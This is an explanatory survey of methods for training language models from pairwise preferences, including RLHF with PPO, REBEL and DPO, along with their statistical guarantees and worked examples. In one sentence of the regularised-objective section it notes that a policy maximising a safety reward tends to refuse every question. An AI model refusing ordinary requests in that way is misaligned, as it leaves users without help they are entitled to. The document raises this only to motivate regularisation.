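# Training language models from pairwise preferences: methods and their statistical guarantees

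## Comparison data, the training objective and what a guarantee states

Training from pairwise preferences adjusts a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. People, or other models in their place, mark the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers then train the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones, while a penalty keeps it close to the starting version. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022 and which was also used for ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 2.

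Comparisons are appealing partly for practical reasons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and that for qualities such as tone or politeness there may be no single correct answer to write. But each comparison carries little information, only one noisy bit about which of two texts is better. Most of the theory on how much can be learned from such data uses the same few mathematical objects.

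### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

A language model reads a prompt x and generates a response y one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. This distribution is called a policy and written π(y | x). The theory mostly treats the whole response as a single choice that earns a reward. Training starts from a base model, written π_ref, and penalises the policy for moving away from it. Developers have usually already trained the base model on examples of good answers.

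A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models, a user asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. The responses came from different models, and neither has to be the model being trained. Many theorems assume that the base model generated both responses, but *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate symbol, μ, for whatever distribution the responses came from.

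To learn from labels one needs a hypothesis about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. Each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. A judge then prefers the third to the first with probability σ(2), or about 88%. The judge prefers the second to the first with probability σ(1), or about 73%, and the third to the second with the same probability.

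One justification for the formula comes from economics. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge who perceives each reward with random error and picks the response whose perceived reward is higher. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the logistic formula follows exactly.

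The model restricts the preferences it can represent, however. In the example, the 73% figures determine the 88% figure, because the odds multiply along the chain. The model cannot represent a cycle in which judges prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. In its basic form, it also assumes that all judges share the same hidden rewards, although, as Liu and colleagues stress, annotators differ in expertise, attention and values.

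Even when the model is exactly right, comparisons can determine rewards only up to an added constant, which may differ from prompt to prompt. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to all three rewards changes no probability. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats two reward functions as equivalent when their difference depends only on the prompt. No number of comparisons can separate equivalent rewards or show whether the responses to a prompt are all excellent or all poor.

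Researchers choose the constant by convention. Zeng and colleagues fix the reward of one reference response. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) takes the reward to be a weighted sum of known features and requires the weights to add up to zero.

The labels determine the scale of the rewards only under an assumption about how noisy the judging is. Under the standard model, doubling the rewards in the example would raise the 88% to 98%, and this change would be visible in the labels. But if judges are less reliable than that model assumes, by some unknown common factor, the labels determine only the product of reliability and reward.

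### The regularised objective and its solution

With a reward in hand, the obvious aim would be to maximise its average. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is the wrong target for theory. A policy that maximises reward alone generally gives one response per prompt, with no variety, and a policy that maximises a reward for safety tends to refuse every question. Fitted rewards are also imperfect, and hard optimisation finds their mistakes. Practitioners accordingly maximise a regularised objective:

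J_β(π) = (average reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over prompts and over responses that π generates. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The weight β > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the base model. Xiong and colleagues write η for this weight, but elsewhere η often stands for 1/β.

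If every policy is available, this problem has an exact solution. Rafailov and colleagues give the derivation, which takes a few lines. For a single prompt, define

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all responses. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

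Now put this expression for r into the objective. The base-model terms cancel, and what remains is

J_β(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_opt, by a standard inequality for KL divergence. So π_opt is the unique best policy, and any other policy has a lower objective value, by exactly β times its KL divergence from π_opt. Comparisons cannot determine a constant added to all the rewards for a prompt, but this constant does not affect π_opt because it multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels.

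Suppose the three responses have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are still 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. Multiplying each base probability by exp(reward) gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which sum to 2.793. Dividing by this sum gives the optimal probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35, and the KL divergence from the base distribution is about 0.32 nats.

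Nobody can carry out this calculation for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. The formula defines the target model but does not give a practical way to obtain it.

### Measuring distance from the base model

KL is one of several ways to measure how far a policy has moved, and the theorems often turn on a less familiar one. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define the coverage coefficient of a policy as

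C(π) = average of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over responses that π generates,

for the case where the base model supplied the responses in the data. In the example the optimal policy's probability ratios are 0.358, 0.973 and 2.645. Weighting them by 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 gives a coverage coefficient of about 1.75. The base model itself scores 1, the lowest possible value. A policy that always returns the third response scores 1 / 0.2 = 5.

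The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is half the average of (ratio − 1)² over the base model's responses, so C = 1 + 2χ². For the optimal policy, χ² is about 0.37. Many textbooks leave out the factor of one half, so constants from different papers may not be directly comparable. In the convention used here, KL is never more than twice χ², but χ² has no bound in terms of KL, which is why a KL penalty can be too weak for some purposes.

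The coverage C(π) lets us bound a fitted reward's error on the trained policy's responses using its error on the base model's responses. Suppose the reward's squared error, averaged over the base model's responses, is 0.04. The trained policy generates responses in different proportions, so the reward's average error under that policy can differ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average absolute error under π is at most √(C(π) × 0.04). This bound is 0.26 for the optimal policy and 0.45 for the policy that always returns the third response. The second bound is attained if all the error is on the third response. The base model produces that response a fifth of the time, so an error of 0.45 there makes the average squared error 0.04.

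Song and colleagues use a stricter convention, the largest ratio instead of the average, so "good coverage" can mean different things in different papers. Under their convention, the value is 2.65 for the optimal policy and still 5 for the policy that always returns the third response.

The table compares five policies on the example. The second, third and fourth are the exact optima for β = 2, β = 1 and β = 0.5. The objective column uses β = 1 for every policy.

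| Policy | Probabilities | Average reward | KL (nats) | Coverage coefficient | Objective at β = 1 | Win rate over base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Optimum for β = 2 | 0.325, 0.322, 0.353 | 1.03 | 0.08 | 1.18 | 0.94 | 57% |
| Optimum for β = 1 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.75 | 1.03 | 63% |
| Optimum for β = 0.5 | 0.037, 0.163, 0.801 | 1.76 | 0.92 | 3.30 | 0.85 | 71% |
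| Always the third response | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 5.00 | 0.39 | 76% |

### What a theorem can bound

Theorems about preference training can guarantee quite different things, as the table shows. On average reward, the best policy always returns the third response, and the β = 1 optimum scores 0.65 lower. On the regularised objective, the β = 1 optimum scores higher, and always returning the third response is worse than no training at all. A suboptimality gap is the amount by which a trained policy falls short of some comparison policy, and it means little unless the reader knows which of the two scores it refers to. Huang and colleagues bound the gap on reward alone, while Xiong and colleagues study the regularised objective.

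Other results concern the win rate, the probability that a response from one policy beats a response from another to the same prompt. In the example, it is computed from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, with identical responses counting as a half. It rises with reward but levels off. Even the policy with the highest possible reward wins only 76% of the time against the base model, because the base model sometimes returns the third response too and because judges are noisy. Unlike average reward, the win rate is still meaningful when no hidden reward exists. Some theorems also bound the policy's distance from the base model, since a method derived from a KL penalty may not keep KL small in practice.

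A guarantee may also concern the accuracy of the fitted reward, which is easily mistaken for a guarantee about the policy. Zhu and colleagues bound the error in the reward's feature weights by a constant times √((d + log(1/δ)) / n), where n is the number of comparisons, d the number of features and δ a small chance of failure. This error counts only the directions in which the compared responses differed. If a response was never compared with anything, its reward could be badly wrong without affecting the bound. They also show that for every n above 1 there are cases where the policy that picks the response with the highest fitted reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 in true reward, even though the bound on the reward error shrinks as n grows.

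### Reading "with probability 1 − δ, n comparisons suffice for gap ε"

The main theorem of Huang and colleagues is a good specimen of the standard form. Their method is a variant of direct preference training with a χ² penalty. With the penalty weight suitably chosen for a given comparison policy π_c, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the trained policy falls short of π_c, on true average reward, by at most a constant times

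V · e^(2R) · √(C(π_c) · log(|Π| / δ) / n).

Here R is the upper limit of the true reward, V bounds the differences between the rewards that candidate policies can encode, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. To find how many comparisons suffice for a gap of ε, set the expression equal to ε and solve for n:

n ≈ V² · e^(4R) · C(π_c) · log(|Π| / δ) / ε².

The probability 1 − δ refers to the randomness in the dataset, which comes from the choice of prompts, the responses sampled from the base model and the judges' noisy preferences. A policy covered by a 99% guarantee may still give bad responses much more often than 1% of the time, because the 99% does not refer to individual answers and ε bounds only an average. Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra comparisons, since δ appears inside a logarithm, and cutting it from 0.05 to 0.005 adds only 2.3 to that factor. Halving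 ε takes four times as many comparisons.

The number of policies represents the model's flexibility. A neural network has infinitely many settings, so standard arguments replace this number with a measure of how many settings are meaningfully distinct.

The formula uses the coverage coefficient of π_c alone, so the result is a single-policy guarantee, meaning that the data need to cover only the policy one hopes to match. In the example, the coefficient is 1.75 for the β = 1 optimum and 5 for the policy that always returns the third response, so matching the latter takes nearly three times the data. An all-policy guarantee would use the largest coefficient among all candidates, 5 in this case, even if one only wanted to match the optimum. This difference matters little with three responses but a great deal with long texts, because a particular response of 200 tokens, each with probability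 one half, has a base probability of about 10^(−60), and the policy that always returns it has a coverage coefficient of about 10^60.

A theorem of this kind is much better at showing how the required number of comparisons changes with coverage or precision than at setting an annotation budget. With 1,000 candidate policies, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and a coefficient of 1.75, n is about 1,700 before the factors in V and R are included. With R = 2 and V = 4, those factors multiply n by nearly 48,000, to more than 80 million, and this still leaves out the theorem's unspecified constant. Most of this increase comes from e^(4R). When two rewards are far apart, the label is almost certain in advance, so it reveals little about how far apart they are. Huang and colleagues regard this exponential factor as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model and note that earlier analyses share it. The theorem also gives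 only an upper bound, so fewer comparisons might be enough. Proving that they are not would require a separate lower bound.

### Where the shortfall comes from

Increasing n, the number of comparisons in the formula's denominator, reduces only sampling error. In the example, suppose judges compare the first and third responses 20 times and prefer the third in 16. The true rate is 88%, but the estimate is 80%, which gives a reward difference of 1.39 instead of 2. Someone who knew the second response's reward exactly and applied the closed-form solution to this estimate would lose about 0.046 on the regularised objective. More comparisons would shrink this loss towards zero.

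Suppose instead that the rewards are known perfectly, but the model can only represent policies that give the second and third responses equal probability. Its best policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.185, 0.407 and 0.407, which falls short of the optimum by 0.036, and more data will not help. This is misspecification, which means that the class of candidates does not contain the right answer. Huang and colleagues rule it out by assuming realizability, meaning that the class contains the optimal policy for their penalised objective. The Bradley–Terry model can also fail if preferences run in cycles or if judges disagree systematically. Liu and colleagues cite recent work by Shi and colleagues that likewise separates the difference between reward-based and direct training into representation error and statistical error.

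Training can also stop before reaching the optimum. A run that aimed for the β = 1 optimum but ended at the second policy in the table would lose 0.082, even with perfect data and a perfect model class. Most of the statistical theorems do not cover this loss because they are about the exact maximiser of a training objective, which gradient descent only approximates in practice.

### Four ways to use the comparisons

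Methods differ in how they get from comparisons to a policy, and so in which of these errors they are most exposed to.

- The two-stage route fits a reward model, a function that scores responses, and then uses reinforcement learning to maximise its scores minus the KL penalty.
- The direct route uses the closed-form solution to express the reward through the policy's own probabilities, so that training on the comparisons adjusts the policy in one step.
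- Iterative methods gather fresh comparisons during training, on responses from the policy as it changes.
- A fourth family drops the hidden reward as the goal and aims at a high win rate, or at a specified target distribution over responses.

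## Fitting a reward model and then optimising against it

In the two-stage route, developers fit the reward model and freeze it before training the policy. The case for the extra stage is that a reward model is easier to estimate and control than a policy. It returns one number per response, whereas a policy has to spread probability over every possible text. Developers can test the reward model on held-out comparisons, and they can clip or rescale its output so that no response receives an enormous score. It can also score responses that nobody has labelled, so a fixed set of human judgements can guide training on any number of new responses.

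Scoring unlabelled responses works only if they share features with labelled ones. Song and colleagues describe three responses by the feature vectors (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). If the features have weights 0 and 2, the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, as in the running example. Comparisons between the first two responses show that the second is better by 1, so the second weight must exceed the first by 2. The third response therefore beats the first by 2, although no judge has seen it. Song and colleagues also simulated 100 responses with 16 features and generated 10,000 comparisons among 50 of them, excluding the best response. Two-stage training still raised the probability of the best response. Direct training did too, so the simulation is better evidence that shared features help than that a separate reward model does. They suggest that separate reward models generalise better, but only as a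 hypothesis to explain why their own modified direct method still fell short of PPO on summarisation.

### Estimating the reward

Write y_w for the preferred response in a comparison and y_l for the other. The usual estimate is the reward function that maximises the log-likelihood

ℓ(r) = sum over comparisons of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Each term is the log of the probability the reward model gave to the judge's label. If the model scores one response 2 points higher than the other, the term is −0.13 when the judge prefers that response and −2.13 when the judge prefers the other. With unlimited data, the true reward maximises this sum, because any other predicted probabilities have a lower average log score.

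Liu and colleagues explain that developers usually build a reward model by replacing a pretrained language model's output layer with one that returns a single number. Developers then train the whole network on the comparisons. Most of the theory simplifies this by freezing every layer except the last. The frozen layers then produce a fixed list of features φ(x, y), with 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3, and the reward is the weighted sum θ·φ(x, y). The difference between two rewards is θ·(φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l)), so the fit is an ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences, with no intercept.

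InstructGPT's labellers ranked several responses at a time, and OpenAI split each ranking of K responses into K(K−1)/2 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking are not independent, but Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimate of the reward model's weights still converges to the true values, although using a likelihood for the whole ranking gives a less variable estimate once the dataset is large.

### How accurate the fitted rewards are

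The full form of Zhu and colleagues' error bound also shows how it depends on the range of the rewards. Let x_i be the feature difference in the i-th comparison and θ̂ the fitted weights. Leaving out a small regularisation term, with probability at least 1 − δ

√( average over i of [(θ̂ − θ)·x_i]² ) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) ).

The left side is the typical error in the fitted reward differences over the pairs that judges compared. On the right, C is a constant, d is again the number of features, and γ depends on the range.

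Song and colleagues use a similar result for reward models that need not be linear. If the true reward is among |𝓡| candidates, the mean squared error in reward differences, over new pairs from the same source as the data, is at most a constant times κ² log(|𝓡|/δ)/n, where κ plays the role of 1/γ. This result bounds only prediction error. Zhu and colleagues tried to bound the error in the weights of a non-linear model, but their bound includes a term that does not shrink as n grows.

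The factor 1/γ is where the exponential dependence on the reward range comes from. If M is the largest reward difference the model can represent, then

γ = 1 / (2 + e^M + e^(−M)),

which is the slope of the logistic curve at M. The curve is steepest at zero, where the slope is 0.25. At a reward difference of 5 the preference probability is 0.993 and the slope is about 0.007. Raising the difference from 5 to 6 moves the probability only to 0.998.

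Estimating the difference in reward between two responses with a standard error of 0.5 takes 16 comparisons if the responses are about equally good. If the true difference is 5, it takes about 600, because fewer than one label in a hundred favours the worse response, and the size of the difference can be estimated only from how often that happens.

The theorem requires n to grow with 1/γ², so going from evenly matched pairs to M = 5 multiplies the requirement by about 1,400, compared with 38 in the calculation above. The theorem's figure is larger because the proof combines the flattest part of the curve with the noisiest possible labels, whereas labels on lopsided pairs actually contain very little noise. Both figures grow exponentially with M, and avoiding that growth requires methods that choose new comparisons during training.

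### A well-fitted reward and a bad policy

Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the reward error shrinks but the loss in true reward persists. The example has four responses and three features, whose true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9. Judges compare the first response with the second n − 1 times and the second with the third once.

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward after one unlucky label |
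|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| Second | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| Third | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The fourth response is the best. It never appears in a comparison, but the first and second responses differ only in the one feature it has, so the data give a very good estimate of that feature's weight. The weight of the first feature depends only on the single comparison between the second and third responses. The worse response wins that comparison with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. When it does, the likelihood keeps rising with the first weight until the weights reach their size limit. With that limit at 2, as in the proof, the fitted first weight is about 1.36 instead of −1.

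The policy that picks the response with the highest fitted reward then returns the first or second response and loses at least 1 in true reward. Averaging over all outcomes gives the expected loss of at least 0.1, though the written proof covers only n above 500. The reward model still looks excellent, because with n = 10,000 the mistake affects one comparison in 10,000 and adds only about 0.024 to the typical error in reward differences.

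The construction is artificial in that its dataset grows by repeating a single comparison, whereas a real dataset would usually gain many different comparisons. In real data, the same problem arises with kinds of response that remain rare.

### Pessimistic estimates

Zhu and colleagues repair this by scoring each policy at the worst rewards that the data still allow. They take every weight vector within the error bound of θ̂ and compute the policy's average reward under the least favourable one. They then choose the policy with the best such value. For linear rewards the value has a closed form:

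pessimistic value of π = fitted average reward of π − f · u(π).

Here f is the right side of the error bound. The quantity u(π) measures how poorly the comparisons cover the features of π's responses. It equals √(mᵀ Σ⁻¹ m), where m is π's average feature vector minus a chosen reference vector, and Σ is the average of x_i x_iᵀ over the comparisons.

In the example, with the third response as the reference, u is about 1 for the fourth response and about √n for the first two. Since f shrinks like 1/√n, the deduction shrinks to zero for the fourth response as data accumulate, but not for the first two. The method therefore ends up choosing the fourth response, and its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

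The general guarantee concerns true average reward, without a KL term. With probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy falls short of any comparison policy π_c by at most a constant times

√( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) ) · u(π_c).

Only the coverage of π_c appears. To see why, split the shortfall into three parts:

- the true value of π_c minus its pessimistic value;
- the pessimistic value of π_c minus that of the chosen policy;
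- the pessimistic value of the chosen policy minus its true value.

The second part is never positive, because the chosen policy has the highest pessimistic value. The third is never positive when the true weights lie in the allowed set, because the worst-case value then cannot exceed the true value. That leaves only the uncertainty about π_c. Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If there are more than six features and enough data, and u for the best policy may be as large as Λ, no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than a constant times Λ√(d/n).

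Nobody can run this procedure exactly on a neural network, and extending its single-policy guarantee to general reward models is computationally difficult. Zhu and colleagues see the usual KL penalty for moving away from the base model as a practical substitute, and their analysis as a reason to use it, but the substitute is imperfect. If the base model gives each of the four responses a probability of 25% and β = 1, then after the unlucky label, the policy that maximises the fitted regularised objective has a true average reward of −0.74, worse than the base model's −0.45. The penalty discourages responses that the base model rarely produces, and these are the poorly measured ones only if the base model also supplied the responses that judges compared.

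### Policy gradients and PPO

The second stage maximises the regularised objective with the fitted reward r̂ in place of the true one, working from sampled responses. For a response from the current policy, define the penalised score

s(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

The fitted objective is the average of s over the policy's own responses. Its gradient is the average of s(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x), where ∇log π(y | x) is the direction of change in the network's parameters that makes y more likely. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, follows this gradient. It samples a response and makes it more likely in proportion to its score, or less likely if the score is negative.

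This gradient is correct on average but very noisy. If every response scores between 7 and 8, each update pushes up the probability of whatever the policy sampled, and the useful signal lies only in the small differences between scores. Subtracting a baseline, such as 7.5, from each score removes most of the noise. The average gradient stays the same as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled response, because ∇log π averages to zero under the policy.

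Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, adds a learned baseline and a limit on each update. One round goes as follows:

1. The current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores them, and the program subtracts the KL penalty, usually token by token.
3. A second trained network, called the critic, predicts the score. The actual score minus the prediction is the advantage A.
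4. The program takes several gradient steps on the same batch, maximising the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A). Here ρ is the response's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. In practice the program computes ρ for each token.
5. The program discards the batch, and the updated policy generates a new one.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and a response did better than predicted. Its contribution to the objective rises as the policy makes it more likely, but stops rising once the response is 1.2 times as likely as when it was sampled. This limit resets every round, so a probability that grew by a factor of 1.2 in each of 100 rounds would end up about 80 million times larger. Clipping therefore cannot replace the KL penalty, which always measures distance from the base model.

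In *REBEL*, Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) argue that PPO is an odd fit for language models because it was designed for small networks learning control tasks from scratch. With language models, it requires holding four large networks in memory: the policy, the base model, the reward model and the critic. Clipping removes the gradient from responses whose probabilities have already moved too far, but it cannot guarantee that the new policy stays close to the old one. It also treats all responses alike and wastes the data from every response it clips. Implementations of PPO are known to perform very differently because of seemingly unimportant details.

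### Simpler policy gradients

REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline needs no critic. It samples several responses to each prompt and uses the average score of the others as each response's baseline. Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6. The last has a baseline of 2 and an advantage (score minus baseline) of 4, while the first has a baseline of 3.67 and an advantage of −2.67. A response's baseline does not depend on that response, so the gradient estimate is still correct on average. With two responses per prompt, the update makes the higher-scoring one more likely and the other less likely, in proportion to the gap between their scores.

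Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also compares responses within a group. It subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For the same four scores, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. If the scores were 100 times closer together, the advantages would be the same. This keeps the size of the updates steady, but prompts whose responses get nearly equal scores count as much as prompts with large differences. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and moves the KL penalty from the score into the training loss, where its gradient is easy to get wrong.

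When all responses to a prompt receive the same score, neither method can use that prompt to improve the model. This is one of several ways a weak reward signal can stall training.

### REBEL

Gao and colleagues propose replacing the policy gradient with a regression. Each round starts from a more modest problem than the full objective, which is to maximise average reward minus (1/η) times the KL divergence from the current policy π_t. The base model plays no part in this penalty, and η sets the size of the step. The closed-form solution is familiar:

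π_next(y | x) = π_t(y | x) · exp(η · r̂(x, y)) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms and subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another cancels Z(x):

(1/η) · [ log(π_next(y | x) / π_t(y | x)) − log(π_next(y′ | x) / π_t(y′ | x)) ] = r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′).

Every term in this equation can be computed. REBEL samples one response from the current policy and another from either the current policy or an existing dataset. It scores both with the reward model, then adjusts the policy to minimise the squared difference between the equation's two sides, without using a critic or clipping.

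The running example starts from the base model with η = 0.5. The first and third responses differ in reward by 2, so a round should raise the third's log-ratio by 1 relative to the first's. If every regression is exact, one round takes the policy from probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.325, 0.322 and 0.353, which is the optimum for β = 2. The second round reaches the optimum for β = 1, and the fourth reaches the optimum for β = 0.5. Further rounds approach the policy that always returns the third response. Stopping early therefore has the same effect here as a KL penalty. To settle at the optimum for a fixed β instead, the method can use the penalised score s in place of the reward. With β = 1 and the same η, each exact round then halves the remaining distance to the optimum, measured in log-ratios.

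If each regression is exact, these rounds are mirror descent, an old optimisation method whose shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T rounds. In practice the regressions are approximate, but Gao and colleagues prove that if the regression errors stay small, the resulting policy achieves nearly as much reward as any policy that the collected data cover.

Their experiments favour REBEL, though the margins on general chat are modest. On a summarisation task with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, it did better than PPO, REINFORCE, the leave-one-out method and direct preference training. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reached a length-adjusted win rate of 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated chat benchmark, and scored 8.16 out of 10 on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark. Song and colleagues measured the starting model at 26.0% and 8.10.

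### How far the optimum can move

Bounded rewards lead to a simple guarantee about distance from the base model. Suppose every fitted reward lies between −R′ and R′, and let π̂ be the policy that maximises the fitted objective. The base model is one of the candidates and pays no penalty, so π̂ must do at least as well:

(average r̂ under π̂) − β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) ≥ (average r̂ under π_ref).

The two averages differ by at most 2R′. Rearranging gives

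KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

Song and colleagues prove this for the exact optimum, but the same argument applies to any policy that scores higher than the base model on the fitted objective, including one from an unfinished training run. The bound can be loose. Shifting the example's rewards to −1, 0 and 1 gives R′ = 1, so at β = 1 the bound is 2 nats, while the optimum is 0.32 nats from the base model.

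The argument depends on the bound R′. If the reward model could give an unlimited score to a response that the base model almost never produces, the trained policy could shift towards that response and the KL divergence could grow without limit. Song and colleagues consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas the implicit rewards in direct training have no natural limit. But if the true rewards span a wider range than the clipped ones, clipping introduces an error that remains however many comparisons judges make.

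A small KL divergence is also weak protection, because it still allows the policy to make rare responses far more likely. A policy within 2 nats of the base model can give a 10% chance to a response that the base model produces about once in five billion attempts. The exact optimum has a limit on such increases, because its probability ratios are exp(r̂/β)/Z(x) and therefore never exceed exp(2R′/β). With R′ = 1, this limit is 7.4 at β = 1 but nearly 500 million at β = 0.1.

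### From reward error to policy error

Let π_opt maximise the regularised objective with the true reward, and let e(y) be the true reward of a response minus its fitted reward. Song and colleagues show that the suboptimality gap on the regularised objective satisfies

J_β(π_opt) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (average e under π_opt) − (average e under π̂).

The proof uses the fact that replacing true rewards with fitted ones changes each policy's objective by that policy's average e and leaves the KL term unchanged. Since π̂ is at least as good as π_opt on the fitted objective, any advantage π_opt has on the true objective can be no larger than the difference between their average errors. An error that is the same for all responses to a prompt cancels in this difference, so it doesn't matter that comparisons cannot detect such an error.

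The errors here are averages over the responses of π_opt and π̂, but the estimation bound applies to responses from the data. Coverage connects the two. If the base model supplied the compared responses and neither policy makes any response more than C times as likely as the base model does, then

J_β(π_opt) − J_β(π̂) ≤ C · √(mean squared error in reward differences on base-model pairs).

Substituting the estimation bound shows that the gap is at most a constant times C · κ · √(log(|𝓡|/δ)/n). Song and colleagues take C to be the largest probability ratio of any policy within 2R′/β nats of the base model. Their proof requires π_opt to lie within that distance too, which it does if the true rewards also stay between −R′ and R′.

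Each step makes the bound looser. In the earlier example of sampling error, where the third response's reward was estimated from 20 comparisons to be 1.39 above the first's instead of 2, the actual gap was 0.046. The difference in average errors is 0.093, and the bound through coverage, with C = 2.65, is 0.92, which is 20 times the actual gap.

The data must cover both the fitted optimum and the comparison policy, whereas the pessimistic method needs coverage only of the comparison policy. The fitted optimum tends to favour responses whose rewards are overestimated, and without pessimism its own error stays in the bound. Lowering β makes this worse because it raises the upper limit on C exponentially, and lowering it too far produces the overoptimisation that researchers observe in practice.

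The inequality also assumes that π̂ maximises the fitted objective. If PPO or another algorithm stops short of that maximum, the gap can grow by up to the size of the shortfall.

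## Fitting the policy directly to the comparisons

Developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons with a single loss, much as they would train a classifier. This removes the need for a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023.

The practical case for DPO is strong. It needs only two of PPO's four networks, the policy and the base model. It generates no responses during training and only computes the probabilities of those already in the dataset. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert writes the loss in four lines of code. He recalls that many groups were struggling to build open versions of RLHF when DPO appeared, and that many openly released models followed after people spent several months finding suitable data and settings. The theoretical case is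 that, under certain assumptions, DPO has the same optimum as the two-stage method.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the closed-form solution, rearranged to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x), which nobody can compute, cancels:

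P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( β log(π_opt(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π_opt(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)) ).

REBEL relies on the same cancellation, but it still needs a reward model to supply the difference in rewards. DPO takes its information from the labels. For any policy π, define the implicit reward

r_π(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

The DPO loss is then

L(π) = − average over comparisons of log σ(r_π(x, y_w) − r_π(x, y_l)).

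This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the score. Minimising it fits a reward whose optimal policy is π itself, so no second stage is needed.

In the three-response example with β = 1, the optimal policy's log-ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. The third response's log-ratio is 2 higher than the first's, which equals the difference between their rewards.

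Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewriting the reward this way does not limit which rewards the method can learn, provided every policy is available. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward function puts it in the required form and leaves the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt unchanged. In the example, log Z is 1.03, and subtracting it from 0, 1 and 2 gives the three log-ratios above. The requirement that the policy's probabilities add up to one thus fixes the constant that comparisons cannot determine.

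### What the gradient does

The gradient of the loss is

−β · average of σ(r_π(x, y_l) − r_π(x, y_w)) · [∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)].

A step against this gradient raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other's. The factor σ(…) is a weight between 0 and 1 that increases the more the implicit rewards favour the other response. At the start of training the policy equals the base model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every comparison has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 if the implicit rewards favour the preferred response by 2, and rises to 0.88 if they favour the other response by 2.

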